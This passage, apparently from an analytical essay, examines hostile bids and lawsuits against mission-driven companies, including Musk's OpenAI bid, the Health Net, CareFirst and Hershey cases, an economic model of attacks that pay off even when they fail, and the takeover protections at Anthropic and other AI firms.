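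TBPN's *Elon's $97B OpenAI bid forces legal reckoning over nonprofit-to-for-profit conversion* (2025), a summary of a talk show, predicted that the bid would force Delaware's courts to decide whether Revlon applied. The bid led to no such ruling, because the board refused the offer and OpenAI later decided to leave the nonprofit in control.

### How a public benefit corporation differs

Before Delaware created the PBC in 2013, a for-profit company had little room to refuse a buyer for the sake of a social mission. In 2010 Chandler heard a dispute over craigslist, a classified advertising site that charged for very few of its listings. Its two controlling shareholders had adopted a poison pill against eBay, which owned about 28% of the company and had started a competing site. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture of public service.

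Chandler struck the pill down. He held that directors who had chosen a for-profit form for their company could not use a pill to defend a policy that openly put public service ahead of shareholders' financial interests. Five months later he let Airgas keep its pill, because its directors said they wanted a higher price.

The directors of a Delaware PBC must balance shareholders' returns, the company's stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company materially affects. A judge will generally uphold their decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and did not decide something that no sensible person would approve. If craigslist had been a PBC, it would therefore have had a much better argument for its poison pill, although its directors would probably still have had to show under Unocal that the threat was real and their response proportionate.

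The PBC form probably matters most once a board has decided to sell. Suppose a safety-focused AI company has two offers, $100 a share from a competitor that would close its safety team and $90 from a buyer that would keep it. If both offers were equally certain to go through, an ordinary company's directors would have to take the $100, but a PBC's directors could probably take the $90. The form would matter less if the directors did not want to sell at all, because under Time and Airgas an ordinary board can already refuse both offers if it has a credible long-term plan.

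Delaware's courts have not settled how Revlon applies to a PBC, so directors who accepted the $90 bid would face some legal risk. They could probably defend accepting the $100 bid too. Only shareholders, not the public the company promises to benefit, can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests. Those suing generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%.

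PBC status also does not change who elects the directors. A competitor can still try to persuade shareholders to replace a board that refuses its bid, unless someone else has the power to appoint directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

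## Rival bids for nonprofit assets: Health Net, CareFirst and Hershey

Takeover law gave Musk's group almost no power over OpenAI's nonprofit, so the group's bid could matter only through the officials who supervise charities. Officials in California, Maryland and Pennsylvania had already dealt with outside offers for charitable assets from bidders who also could not force a sale. These offers helped the charity when an official with power over the deal treated them as evidence of what the assets were worth, but a high price did not settle whether the charity should sell at all.

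### Health Net and its outside bidders

In March 1991 the managers of Health Net asked California's Department of Corporations to let them convert it from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. Health Net was the state's second-largest health maintenance organisation (HMO), a kind of insurer that provides care through particular doctors and hospitals for a flat fee. An HMO that converted had to give its fair market value to a charity. The accounting firm Ernst & Young valued Health Net at $108 million. Health Net would pay $15 million at once and the rest over 15 years from its earnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*. Thirty-two managers would own the new company.

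Health Net had earned $42.6 million the year before, so the charity would have received the equivalent of about two and a half years' profit. Consumers Union, which publishes Consumer Reports, said the proposed payment was "tens of millions, if not hundreds of millions, short", and outsiders soon offered more.

| Who named the figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Health Net's managers, spring 1991 | $108 million |
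| Pacific Mutual, an insurer | $135 million |
| Shamrock Investments | $200 million |
| Humana, a hospital operator | $225 million |
| Qual-Med, a competing HMO | $300 million |
| Health Net's managers, November 1991 | $127 million |

Health Net's managers planned to buy the company for just $1.5 million once it had taken on the debt to the charity. They also dominated the board, which would have to accept any other offer and showed no interest in one. The company had no shareholders for the bidders to appeal to. The Department of Corporations said it could not make the board examine a bid more closely, whatever the price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Receives Another Buyout Offer*.

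But the department could refuse to approve the managers' deal. Thomas Sayles, who became its commissioner that June, said he would either reject the deal or accept it "on terms I find acceptable". The Los Angeles Times' *HMO Decision Is Stiff First Test for Regulator* (1991) reported that his predecessors had cleared 28 HMO conversions and that Consumers Union accused the department of letting executives loot the public trust. The department asked Health Net for a new valuation, and by November the managers had raised their figure only to $127 million, still below every outside price.

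Sayles approved the conversion in early 1992 on much better terms for the charity. Health Net had to pay the new California Wellness Foundation $75 million immediately and another $225 million plus interest over 15 years. The foundation also received 80% of the shares, which carried no votes unless it sold them. The managers got the other 20%, with all the votes, for their $1.5 million.

The promised payments came to $300 million, exactly what Qual-Med had offered. It looks as though Sayles used the highest bid as a minimum and then added the shares, though the match may be a coincidence. He was under other pressure too. A deputy commissioner was already rechecking the $108 million when consumer groups first complained, apparently before any outsider had bid. In 2000, two executives of the foundation wrote for Grantmakers In Health that it had ended up with three times the company's original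 figure "largely as the result of public scrutiny". They did not mention the bids, though the public was surely scrutinising those too.

California's next large conversion suggests that a determined regulator can get more for the public without a rival bidder. WellPoint, the state's Blue Cross health plan, offered to give $100 million to charity. Sayles's successor, Gary Mendoza, refused, and the public ended up with $3 billion, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. WellPoint's shares already traded on the stock market, so Mendoza had an outside measure of its value even without a rival bid.

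Qual-Med, like Musk, was a competitor that both bid and sued. In the summer of 1992 it claimed to have a binding contract to buy the foundation's stake for about $400 million, which the foundation denied. Sayles had barred the foundation from selling more than a fifth of its shares within three years, so Qual-Med would have needed his approval even with a contract. Qual-Med also offered the managers $71 million in cash and preferred stock for their stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Qual-Med Sues to Acquire 73% of Health Net* (1992). The managers had paid $1.5 million for their original shares about six months earlier, so even after Sayles's intervention they had probably bought control for far too little.

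Qual-Med did eventually merge with Health Net, in 1994, according to a later Health Net filing. Over time, corporate mergers raised the value of the foundation's assets from about $350 million to more than $1 billion. Since the cash payments were fixed, most of that increase must have come from the stake Sayles added, which ended up mattering more than the cash figure disputed in 1991.

### CareFirst's auction

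CareFirst was a nonprofit that ran the Blue Cross and Blue Shield health plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. In November 2001 it agreed to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint, a national insurer, for $1.3 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, could approve the deal only if he found it was in the public interest. The law required him to check that the public would receive fair value, which could include a premium for control, and that no executive would profit improperly.

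Unlike Health Net, CareFirst held an auction, the procedure that Musk's lawyer later requested for OpenAI. In February 2001, CareFirst invited bids from WellPoint and Trigon Healthcare, a Virginia insurer. Their final bids were equal, and CareFirst chose WellPoint.

Larsen concluded that the auction "appeared designed to, and did, end in a tie on price" (ThinkAdvisor, 2003). With the price equal, CareFirst could negotiate over other things, such as bonuses and its managers' place in the merged company. Its executives would have made $119 million from the merger, Capital News Service (2003) reported. That was about 9% of WellPoint's offer for the whole organisation.

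The report by the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), which Larsen headed, found that CareFirst had treated the two bidders differently. Shortly before the bidders made their final offers, their rankings on key issues changed, in some cases with little or no explanation. CareFirst marked Trigon down largely on "social issues", a deal-maker's term for matters such as jobs, headquarters and who will run the company. CareFirst had not obtained a formal valuation before the bidding and was relying on the regulators to set the price.

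In December 2002, regulators' consultants valued CareFirst at between $1.38 billion and $2.25 billion. The following month, WellPoint raised its offer to $1.37 billion and agreed to pay entirely in cash (ThinkAdvisor, 2003). The new offer was still $10 million below the bottom of the consultants' range.

Larsen rejected the deal on 5 March 2003. He ruled that the auction was flawed and had not produced fair market value, according to a summary by the Maryland General Assembly. He also found that the original bonuses broke a state law against executives taking a share of a charity's assets, and that the "retention bonuses" CareFirst had replaced them with were unlawful too.

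CareFirst had arranged the contest so that price would not decide it, so Trigon's bid did not raise the price. But a losing bidder can still help a regulator by showing how a sale went wrong, even if its offer is no guide to value. In August 2002 Larsen's office took sworn testimony from Trigon's chief executive and one of his deputies, who could describe how CareFirst had run the auction.

A higher price might not have saved the deal, because Larsen also concluded that CareFirst's directors had breached their duty by deciding to convert without recognising the company's nonprofit mission. They had hardly discussed what giving up nonprofit status would mean. CareFirst argued, as OpenAI later would, that it could not raise enough capital as a nonprofit. But the investment firm Blackstone, which examined its finances during the review, found that CareFirst could pay for the investments it needed.

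The economist Beaulieu (2004), in *An Economic Analysis of Health Plan Conversions*, explained why a regulator must consider more than price. A converted insurer can become more profitable by offering better products or running more efficiently, and the public may benefit from either. It can also raise profits by charging patients more or paying doctors less, which only moves money to shareholders. Even if a buyer paid full price for the chance to do that, the conversion would be hard to defend as in the public interest. Beaulieu had analysed the CareFirst deal for an advocacy group that took part in the Washington proceedings, but her distinction does not depend on that work.

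Maryland's legislature then banned CareFirst from converting for five years and replaced its board. In October 2003 the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner ordered CareFirst to ignore the new law, because he considered the company's plan in the District his responsibility. A charity that operates under several authorities can receive contradictory orders. OpenAI avoided this because the attorneys general of Delaware and California reached compatible terms.

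### The Hershey trustees and the $12.5 billion offer

Hershey's trustees wanted a high outside bid. Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, put his controlling shares in a trust in 1918 to support a school for orphans. By 2002 the trust held 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and the shares made up more than half of the trust's assets. In July the trustees announced that they had asked the company to find a buyer, so that the school would depend less on one business.

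The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for Hershey Foods, according to Fortune (2016). Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* rounded this to $12 billion and reported a joint offer from Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes of about $10.2 billion. Both offers were for the whole company, so the trust would have received only its share of the price.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, argued that a sale could hurt Hershey's employees and the town that Milton Hershey had built around his factory, not that the offers were too low. Fisher could not veto the sale, so he went to the county court that supervises trusts. On 4 September Judge Warren Morgan ordered the trustees not to commit to any sale until he had considered the case. A state appeal court upheld the order two weeks later (Colins 2002, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*).

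Morgan regarded the high price as part of the problem, because a higher bid could harm the town even if it benefited the trust. He reasoned that the winner of a bidding contest usually pays a premium and then cuts costs to earn it back, which would probably mean fewer jobs and might mean moving factories.

Morgan also doubted that the school needed the money. In 1999 its own managers had told his court that it had saved about $750 million in income, more than it could ever use. Pennsylvania law did not require a trust as old as this one to diversify. The trustees had also not explained why they could not sell some shares and still keep control. He questioned whether "an immediate premium share price obtained in losing control" was a reasonable exchange for keeping control permanently.

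The trustees replied that they owed their duty to the school and should not let other people's interests guide them. Fortune (2016) also describes the trust's duty under its 1909 deed as supporting the school, not Hershey's shareholders. Judge Pellegrini, who dissented in the appeal, thought the attorney general could challenge a sale agreement once the trustees had made one, but could not take part in their decision beforehand. He argued that otherwise the attorney general could take part in decisions at every charity in Pennsylvania, and that nobody could know whether a sale would do harm until its terms were final.

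This objection is serious, because Fisher was protecting workers and neighbours whom the trust deed did not name as beneficiaries of the school, possibly at the children's expense. He was also running for governor, and the year before he had suggested that the trust diversify, according to Chief Marketer. But Morgan had only paused the sale. If he had waited for a signed agreement, he might have had only a few days to examine it, and a completed sale would have been almost impossible to reverse.

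The trustees gave up the sale that month, and Hershey's shares fell 13% to $64.16. No court decided whether they had the right to sell. In October Morgan lifted his order because there was no longer a sale to stop, but he required the trustees to notify the attorney general promptly if they planned another. Wrigley's offer did not change the trust's holdings or income, but it left the trustees under closer supervision.

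### How far the cases apply to OpenAI

Sayles and Larsen had more direct power than the officials who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. The two health plans could not convert without approval, so each commissioner could hold out for better terms or refuse. Fisher had to persuade a judge, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California would probably have had to do the same if OpenAI had defied them. A competitor's figure is more useful to an official who can block a deal alone than to one who must defend it in court.

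An official also cannot make a bidder keep its offer open. In 1999 WellPoint withdrew a $266 million offer for Colorado's Blue Cross plan, which had not told WellPoint whether it would enforce the conditions of an earlier agreement with another insurer, Anthem. Anthem then offered $155 million, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). WellPoint's higher offer could still serve as evidence that Anthem's price was low, but rejecting Anthem would not have revived it. An official likewise could not have made Musk keep his offer open after OpenAI's board refused it.

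The form of payment makes a larger difference. CareFirst would have been paid entirely in cash, so if the price was $500 million too low, the public would have lost that money for good. OpenAI's nonprofit took 26% of the company in shares. Undervaluing the whole company would not have changed that percentage, and the nonprofit would still have gained as the company grew, as Health Net's foundation did. The percentage therefore mattered at OpenAI, and Musk's cash figure was a poor guide to what it should be.

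OpenAI's nonprofit also kept control. Health Net's foundation received a much larger share of its company, 80%, but the managers held all the votes. The outside bidders for Health Net were offering to pay for control, so if Sayles had left control with the foundation, their bids would have been harder to use as evidence, as Musk's was.

Morgan's question about control applies more strongly to OpenAI than it did to Hershey. A school can teach children without owning a chocolate company if it has enough money. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, which would be much harder without control of an AI company. Morgan's worry about the premium also applies, because a buyer who had paid $97.4 billion for OpenAI would have been under pressure to earn it back, perhaps by releasing models sooner.

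## What the attacker gains when the bid or suit fails

Several of the bidders described so far never bought their targets but still cost a competitor money. Time took on more than $10 billion of debt after Paramount's bid, and Disney paid $18.9 billion more for Fox because Comcast wanted it too. A bidder or plaintiff who benefits from a competitor's losses may come out ahead even if the bid or suit is almost certain to fail.

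### When an attack pays

Suppose a company makes an unsolicited bid for a competitor. On average, the bid pays when

q(V − P) + (1 − q)sD > c

- V is what the target would be worth to the bidder.
- P is the price the bidder offers.
- q is the probability that the bidder completes the purchase.
- D is the damage that the attempt does to the target, such as lost sales or delayed funding.
- s is the share of D that the bidder captures, for instance by winning customers the target loses.
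- c is what the attempt costs the bidder in lawyers, bankers and managers' time.

The first term is the expected profit from winning and the second is the expected gain from losing. D counts only when the bid fails, because a successful bidder owns the damaged company and V already accounts for the damage. For a lawsuit, V is what a win would be worth to the plaintiff, and P is zero.

The numbers in the following examples are hypothetical. A competitor offers $48 billion for a target that is worth $50 billion to it. The bid has a 1% chance of success and costs $30 million to make. While it is open, the target loses $1 billion because customers and investors are nervous, and the bidder captures 10% of that, or $100 million. The expected profit from winning is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, which is less than the bid cost. But the expected gain from losing is 99% of $100 million, or $99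 million. The total is $119 million, almost four times the cost of the bid.

Now suppose the target's directors refuse within days, which limits the damage to $50 million. The expected gain from losing falls to about $5 million and the total expected gain to $25 million, so the bidder loses $5 million on average. With these numbers, the bidder profits on average only if the bid does more than about $101 million of damage.

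A bidder that does not want the target also risks having the directors accept. If the target in the first example were worth only $40 billion to the bidder, a 1% chance of having to pay $48 billion for it would cost $80 million on average. That would leave $19 million of the $99 million, which is less than the cost of the bid. Someone making a sham bid therefore needs a way out. Musk's group had the right to withdraw after due diligence.

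### Raising a competitor's costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might attack a competitor it has no hope of driving out of business. The paper compares the tactic with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors close, then raises its prices. Predatory pricing loses money immediately in return for uncertain profits later. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable straight away, because the competitor soon produces less, and the attacker can then sell more or charge more. The attacker also does not need to be richer than its victim.

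Salop and Scheffman modelled a market leader with many small competitors. Their condition is that the tactic must raise the price the leader can charge, at its existing output, by more than it raises the leader's own average cost:

ΔM ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − m)η)] > ΔA

Here ΔM is the increase in the small competitors' cost of producing one more unit, ΔA is the increase in the leader's average cost, and m is the leader's market share. The elasticities ε and η measure how sharply customers cut their purchases and how sharply the small competitors expand when the price rises. If the leader has half the market and both elasticities are 1, the left side is a third of ΔM. A tactic that adds $3 to the competitors' cost of producing one more unit then pays if it adds less than $1 to the leader's average cost. The tactic works best when customers have no alternative to switch to.

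Musk's attacks on OpenAI fit this model only loosely. xAI was not the market leader, and it raised only one competitor's costs. Legal fees are also mostly a fixed cost. OpenAI owes its lawyers the same amount however many people use ChatGPT, so the fees give it little reason to raise prices. Earlier theory had concentrated on variable costs, and *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extended it to fixed ones. A large enough fixed cost can make a company leave a market or stay out of it, but OpenAI could easily afford its lawyers. An attack on its fundraising had more potential to harm it, because more expensive capital makes every new data centre more expensive.

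A later paper, Salop and Scheffman (1987), covers a tactic closer to a price-setting bid. In "overbuying", a company buys more of an input than it needs, which drives up the price for its competitors. Musk's bid could have similarly driven up what OpenAI's investors had to give the nonprofit. But unlike an overbuyer, which has to pay for what it buys, Musk's group would have paid nothing unless OpenAI accepted.

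A price-setting bid can also hurt someone other than the company that receives it. Comcast's bid made Fox's shareholders richer at Disney's expense. If Musk's bid raised the price of the nonprofit's assets, the charity gained and OpenAI's investors and employees lost. In such cases D is the loss to the attacker's competitor, regardless of who owns the target of the bid.

### Lawsuits that pay without a verdict

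A plaintiff can make money from a case that it would never take to trial. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) gives the example of a plaintiff with a 1% chance of winning $1,000. Filing costs $25 and a trial would cost another $100, so the plaintiff would drop the case before trial. But the defendant must spend $200 on a defence or lose the full $1,000 by default. If the plaintiff demands $180, the defendant saves $20 by paying, and the plaintiff makes a $155 profit.

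This works because the defendant has to spend money before the plaintiff does. A motion to dismiss is the cheapest defence, but Rosenberg and Shavell observed that a skilled plaintiff can write a complaint that survives one, and the defendant then has to gather evidence, which is expensive. Musk's charitable trust claim survived both a motion to dismiss and a request for summary judgment. xAI's trade-secret claims did not survive a motion to dismiss, which probably saved OpenAI a lot in legal fees.

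Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, described a different kind of bluff, in which the defendant cannot tell whether the plaintiff would go to trial. Suppose a trial would cost the defendant $100 and a plaintiff with a good case would settle for $60. If half of all plaintiffs are bluffing, refusing to settle costs the defendant $50 on average, so it should refuse. If only 30% are bluffing, refusing costs $70 on average, so paying everyone $60 is cheaper. Bebchuk showed that bluffers also hurt plaintiffs with good cases, who receive lower offers and have to go to trial more often.

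Neither theory explains Musk's main lawsuit well, because both concern plaintiffs who want a settlement and would avoid a trial, while Musk took his claims to a verdict. OpenAI also had a reason not to settle. Rosenberg and Shavell noted that a defendant who expects many lawsuits may fight one to earn a reputation for toughness, and Musk and his companies brought four against OpenAI in nineteen months.

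*Taking a Financial Position in Your Opponent in Litigation* (Choi and Spier, 2016) provides the theory that best fits a competitor. In its example, a plaintiff expects to win $50 from a company worth $1,000, but a trial would cost each side $60. The plaintiff would lose $10 on the trial alone, but has also sold the company's shares short, a bet that pays 10% of any fall in the company's value. The damages and the company's trial costs would reduce that value by $110, so the plaintiff would gain $11 on the bet and finish $1 ahead. The bet makes an otherwise empty threat to sue believable, so the defendant has to offer more to settle.

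A competitor is in a similar position without buying or selling any shares. The share of the damage that it captures, s, takes the place of the 10% bet. But a short seller can calculate the payoff exactly, whereas nobody knows how much of a loss at OpenAI would go to xAI, how much would go to other companies, and how much would disappear.

A weak case can also improve after the plaintiff files it. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) lists this among the reasons a plaintiff might sue despite expecting to lose. In March 2025 Musk had little more than emails that the judge considered insufficient. By January 2026 he also had Brockman's private notes, which he could not have obtained without suing.

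It is unclear how much Musk's lawsuit hurt OpenAI before the verdict. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* described the verdict as clearing a major legal obstacle to a public sale of OpenAI's shares, so the case may have made that sale riskier or slower. But OpenAI's reported valuation rose more than fivefold while the case was pending, so the lawsuit clearly did not scare off most investors, though the valuation might have risen faster without it.

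### Cheap talk and committed money

A bid does little damage if nobody believes it. Economists call statements "cheap talk" when they cost the speaker nothing, so a pretender can make them as easily as a sincere person. A costly signal is one a pretender would find too expensive to send, such as paying banks to commit money in advance for a purchase.

Suppose the banks in the first example charged 0.5% of the price, or $240 million, for that commitment. A bidder with a 1% chance of success would spend $270 million for an expected gain of $119 million, and would stay away. A bidder with a 20% chance would spend the same amount for an expected gain of $480 million, and would go ahead. Committed financing is therefore good evidence that a bidder thinks it can win. By this test Oracle's offer was more credible than Musk's, although his purchase of Twitter had shown that he could complete a very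 large deal.

Even a bid that isn't very credible can do damage if the people who hear of it have much to lose and can protect themselves by waiting, as was true of PeopleSoft's customers. Attorneys general are harder to influence with unsupported claims because they have the power and time to check them.

Repeated attacks may lose their effect. The hedge fund manager Kyle Bass challenged the patents of drug companies while betting against their shares. Choi and Spier cite a study that found that share prices fell significantly after his first few challenges but not after later ones. They thought investors had probably learned about the later challenges before he filed them. Investors may also have stopped taking him seriously.

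Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft lasted eighteen months, but British takeover rules limit how long a bidder can leave a target uncertain. According to IR Impact's *Takeover Panel aims to pull the plug on virtual bids* (2011), a company could once let the market know that it was considering an offer and keep the target under pressure for a long time without making one. The Takeover Panel, which regulates British bids, proposed giving such bidders four weeks to make an offer or withdraw. A formal offer has a deadline too. The Panel's *Conditions to offers and the offer timetable* (2020) explains that a bidder ordinarily had 60 days to win enough acceptances, because a bid must not hinder a company "for longer than is reasonable".

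In the model, such deadlines reduce D. But they would not have helped OpenAI or PeopleSoft, because the rules cover only companies registered in the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man (Slaughter and May, *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom*, 2026).

### How the target can hit back

Retaliation raises c, often long after the attacker acts. OpenAI answered Musk's bid with counterclaims that could still leave him owing damages, and it sought more than $1 million in legal fees from xAI. Stanciuc reported that xAI gave notice the same day that it would appeal the dismissal of its trade-secret suit.

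OpenAI argued that xAI had sued to discourage its own employees from leaving for a competitor, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). If so, the inequality leaves out a benefit that xAI could get even if it lost in court, because an engineer who has seen former colleagues become the subject of a lawsuit may decide to stay. Keeping a few leading AI researchers could easily be worth more than $1 million to xAI.

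Rosenberg and Shavell showed that, in their model, nuisance suits disappear if losers always pay the winner's legal costs. The defendant could then fight for free and would have no reason to settle. Choi and Spier found that the same rule can also deter frivolous suits by plaintiffs who have bet against the defendant. The rule raises c and, because the defendant recovers its fees, reduces D. But it would not compensate OpenAI for a delayed funding round or a nervous investor, which are the losses most likely to help a competitor.

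A lawsuit also exposes the attacker's documents and conduct. Musk's case revealed his messages to Zuckerberg about the bid. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) reports that he called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting after the researcher warned him that a race to build artificial general intelligence could be unsafe. According to Law360, OpenAI also planned a defence based on Musk's attempts to hire its employees for a competing AI business, but the jury never reached it.

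Disclosure hurt OpenAI too. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told Piedmont Exedra that although OpenAI won, the "worst documentary evidence about its governance" was permanently in the public record. Brockman's notes probably did more harm than Musk's messages, because the notes give outsiders a reason to doubt OpenAI's promises. Disclosure can therefore raise D as well as c, and neither side can know in advance which will rise more.

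Companies that hire from each other often have grounds to countersue. After Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets, OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI asked the judge for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had objected when xAI wanted time to investigate.

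### Competitors who gain without paying

An attacker pays the whole cost but usually shares the benefit with the target's other rivals. SAP pursued PeopleSoft's worried customers without spending anything on a bid. If OpenAI had lost customers or funding because of Musk's attacks, Google, Anthropic and Meta could all have gained along with xAI.

Suppose an attack that costs $30 million would be worth $20 million to each of five competitors. Together they would gain $100 million, but none would attack alone, because the attacker would lose $10 million. Each would prefer that another competitor did it. In a crowded market, this can protect a company from attacks that would be profitable if it had only one competitor.

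A similar problem affects lawsuits that would benefit the public. Shavell (1981), in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, argued that plaintiffs may sue more often than is best for society because they ignore the costs they impose on defendants, or less often because they ignore the benefits to other people. If OpenAI's charity had been about to sell its assets for too little, a successful challenge would have helped beneficiaries worldwide, none of whom would have paid for it.

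Free riding also favours cheap tactics. Zuckerberg did not join Musk's bid, but Meta wrote to California's attorney general. A letter costs so little that it can be worth sending even if most of the benefit goes to other companies.

### The cases compared

| Attempt | Attacker's stake | Who could act on it | Cost imposed | Governance result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk group's bid for OpenAI's nonprofit | Competitor; Musk also a donor | Directors, two attorneys general | Advisers' fees, directors' time, perhaps a dearer restructuring | Refused; may have encouraged special voting rights |
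| Musk's suit against OpenAI | Competitor and donor | Federal judge, advisory jury | Two years of litigation, damaging disclosures | None ordered |
| xAI's trade-secret suit | Competitor losing staff | Federal judge | Over $1 million in legal fees | None sought |
| X and xAI's antitrust suit | Competitor wanting iPhone users | Federal judge, jury due in 2027 | Defence costs so far | None sought |
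| Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft | Competitor | Shareholders, directors, customers | Delayed sales, costly refund promises | Oracle took control |
| Paramount's bid for Time | Competed with Warner in film | Directors, Delaware judges | Over $10 billion of debt | Time bought Warner without a vote |
| Air Products' bid for Airgas | Wanted Airgas's business | Shareholders, directors, Delaware judge | Sixteen months of defence | Three new directors, who also refused |
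| Comcast's bid for Fox | Wanted Fox, as Disney did | Fox's shareholders | $18.9 billion, paid by Disney | Disney bought Fox |
| Outside bids for Health Net | One competitor, several other buyers | State commissioner | Much larger payment to charity | Managers kept control; charity got 80% of shares |
| Trigon's bid for CareFirst | Invited buyer | Insurance commissioner | No increase in price | Commissioner blocked the sale |
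| Wrigley's bid for Hershey | Invited buyer | Trustees, attorney general, county judge | None clear | Trust kept control under closer supervision |

The model explains Oracle's behaviour best, because both terms were probably positive. Oracle had a realistic chance of buying PeopleSoft at a profit, and it competed for the customers that PeopleSoft might lose while the bid was pending.

The first term is probably enough to explain the bids by Comcast and Air Products. Both wanted their targets and raised their offers, as buyers do. Comcast may have been pleased that Disney had to spend an extra $18.9 billion, but there is no sign that it bid for that reason. The damage term isn't needed to explain the bids by Trigon and Wrigley either, because their targets had asked them to bid.

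Musk's bid is harder to judge. Sending a four-page letter without committed financing cost his group little, so even a small gain from disrupting OpenAI would have covered the expense. That makes it plausible that the bid was meant as an attack, but doesn't prove it. If unsolicited bids like this are so cheap, one would expect them to be common among AI companies. Free riding and the risk of a countersuit partly explain why they aren't. Another reason may be that such bids do little damage, as seems to have been true of Musk's.

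The weakest part of the model is s, the share of the target's loss that reaches the attacker. PeopleSoft's lawyers tried to measure D, but none of these cases produced a reliable figure for s. Without one, it is easy to choose a value that makes any attack look profitable.

The model also doesn't predict what happens to the target's governance. Air Products fought much harder than the outside bidders for Health Net but changed its target's governance less. The result depended more on who could act on the bid than on how much the bidder spent.

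### An attacker who wants the mission kept

The inequality assumes that the attacker cares only about its own profit. Public Citizen had no product to sell and could gain nothing from OpenAI's losses, so under the model it would have spent nothing opposing the restructuring. It spent money anyway because it cared about the result.

A further term, gM, can represent this motive. M is how much the attacker values the target keeping its mission, and g is how much the attempt raises the chance of that. If keeping the mission is worth $1 billion to the attacker and a lawsuit raises the chance by five percentage points, the suit is worth $50 million to them even if they lose and gain no customers. This might describe a donor who sues too late to win but draws public attention to a charity's broken promises.

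A large enough M can explain any attack, so the decision to attack is weak evidence of the motive. The details of the attack are better evidence. Someone who mainly wanted to protect the mission would choose tactics that did little incidental damage, ask for terms that bound every future owner, and stop once the mission was safe.

Musk's record on these points is mixed. He offered to drop the bid if OpenAI halted its conversion, as a defender of the mission would have, but a halt would also have helped his company xAI. He kept suing after OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but the group Not For Private Gain, which had no competing business, also thought the final terms fell short.

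The terms of the bid fit less well, since they would not have bound the buyers to any mission. Piedmont Exedra points out that Musk now develops AI inside SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls. He may have sincerely believed that OpenAI had betrayed its founders and also welcomed the chance to slow it down. If so, both sD and gM belong in the calculation, and his conduct does not show which was larger.

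## How exposed the leading AI companies are now

As of December 2026, a competitor cannot buy control of any leading American AI company unless a handful of people agree. Suing is easier. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, the stake that a hostile shareholder needs under Delaware law to sue over the company's mission fell from about $19 billion to $2 million.

| Company | Who could stop a takeover | Who may sue over the mission | Official who can intervene for the mission | Possible opening |
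|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders and a trust | Holders of $2 million in shares | None with that specific job | Founders leaving or disagreeing |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Holders of 2% of the shares; attorneys general | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | A public listing |
| xAI | Musk | Nobody, since it has no legal mission | None | A merger with Tesla |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Nobody | None | None obvious |
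| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody | None | None obvious |

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the company as a public benefit corporation (PBC). It has never been a charity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

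The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the directors to this purpose. It has places for five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. After an early funding round, Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, for the Trust alone. Class T carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove directors, and the number they could elect grew over time. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they have had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, though one of the four seats needs further approval.

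The trustees also choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. As Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, they do not manage the company or set its strategy. Their influence therefore comes mainly from picking directors and giving advice.

The public listing added a second barrier. Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its founders. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Ordinary investors hold Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9%. The general vote elects the three directors the Trust does not choose.

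A competitor that bought every Class A share therefore still could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. Buying out Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, or Google, which owns 13.4%, would not help either. Their Class N shares have no general vote. The shares become Class A when an unconnected buyer acquires them, but they would then only get a portion of the same 49.9% of the vote.

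The founders' barrier has two weak points. The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, and if they have no majority, it splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote. A bidder with most of the Class A votes could then win. The Class F share also disappears if the number of founders at their company stays below three for 90 days. A competitor would have to hire away at least five of the seven to cause this, though Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) mentions that successors can count in founders' place.

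Even that would not give a bidder control. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, much like Airgas's board. A bidder might need several annual elections to win the seats open to shareholders, and the Trust would still elect a majority of the board.

### Who can change the Trust

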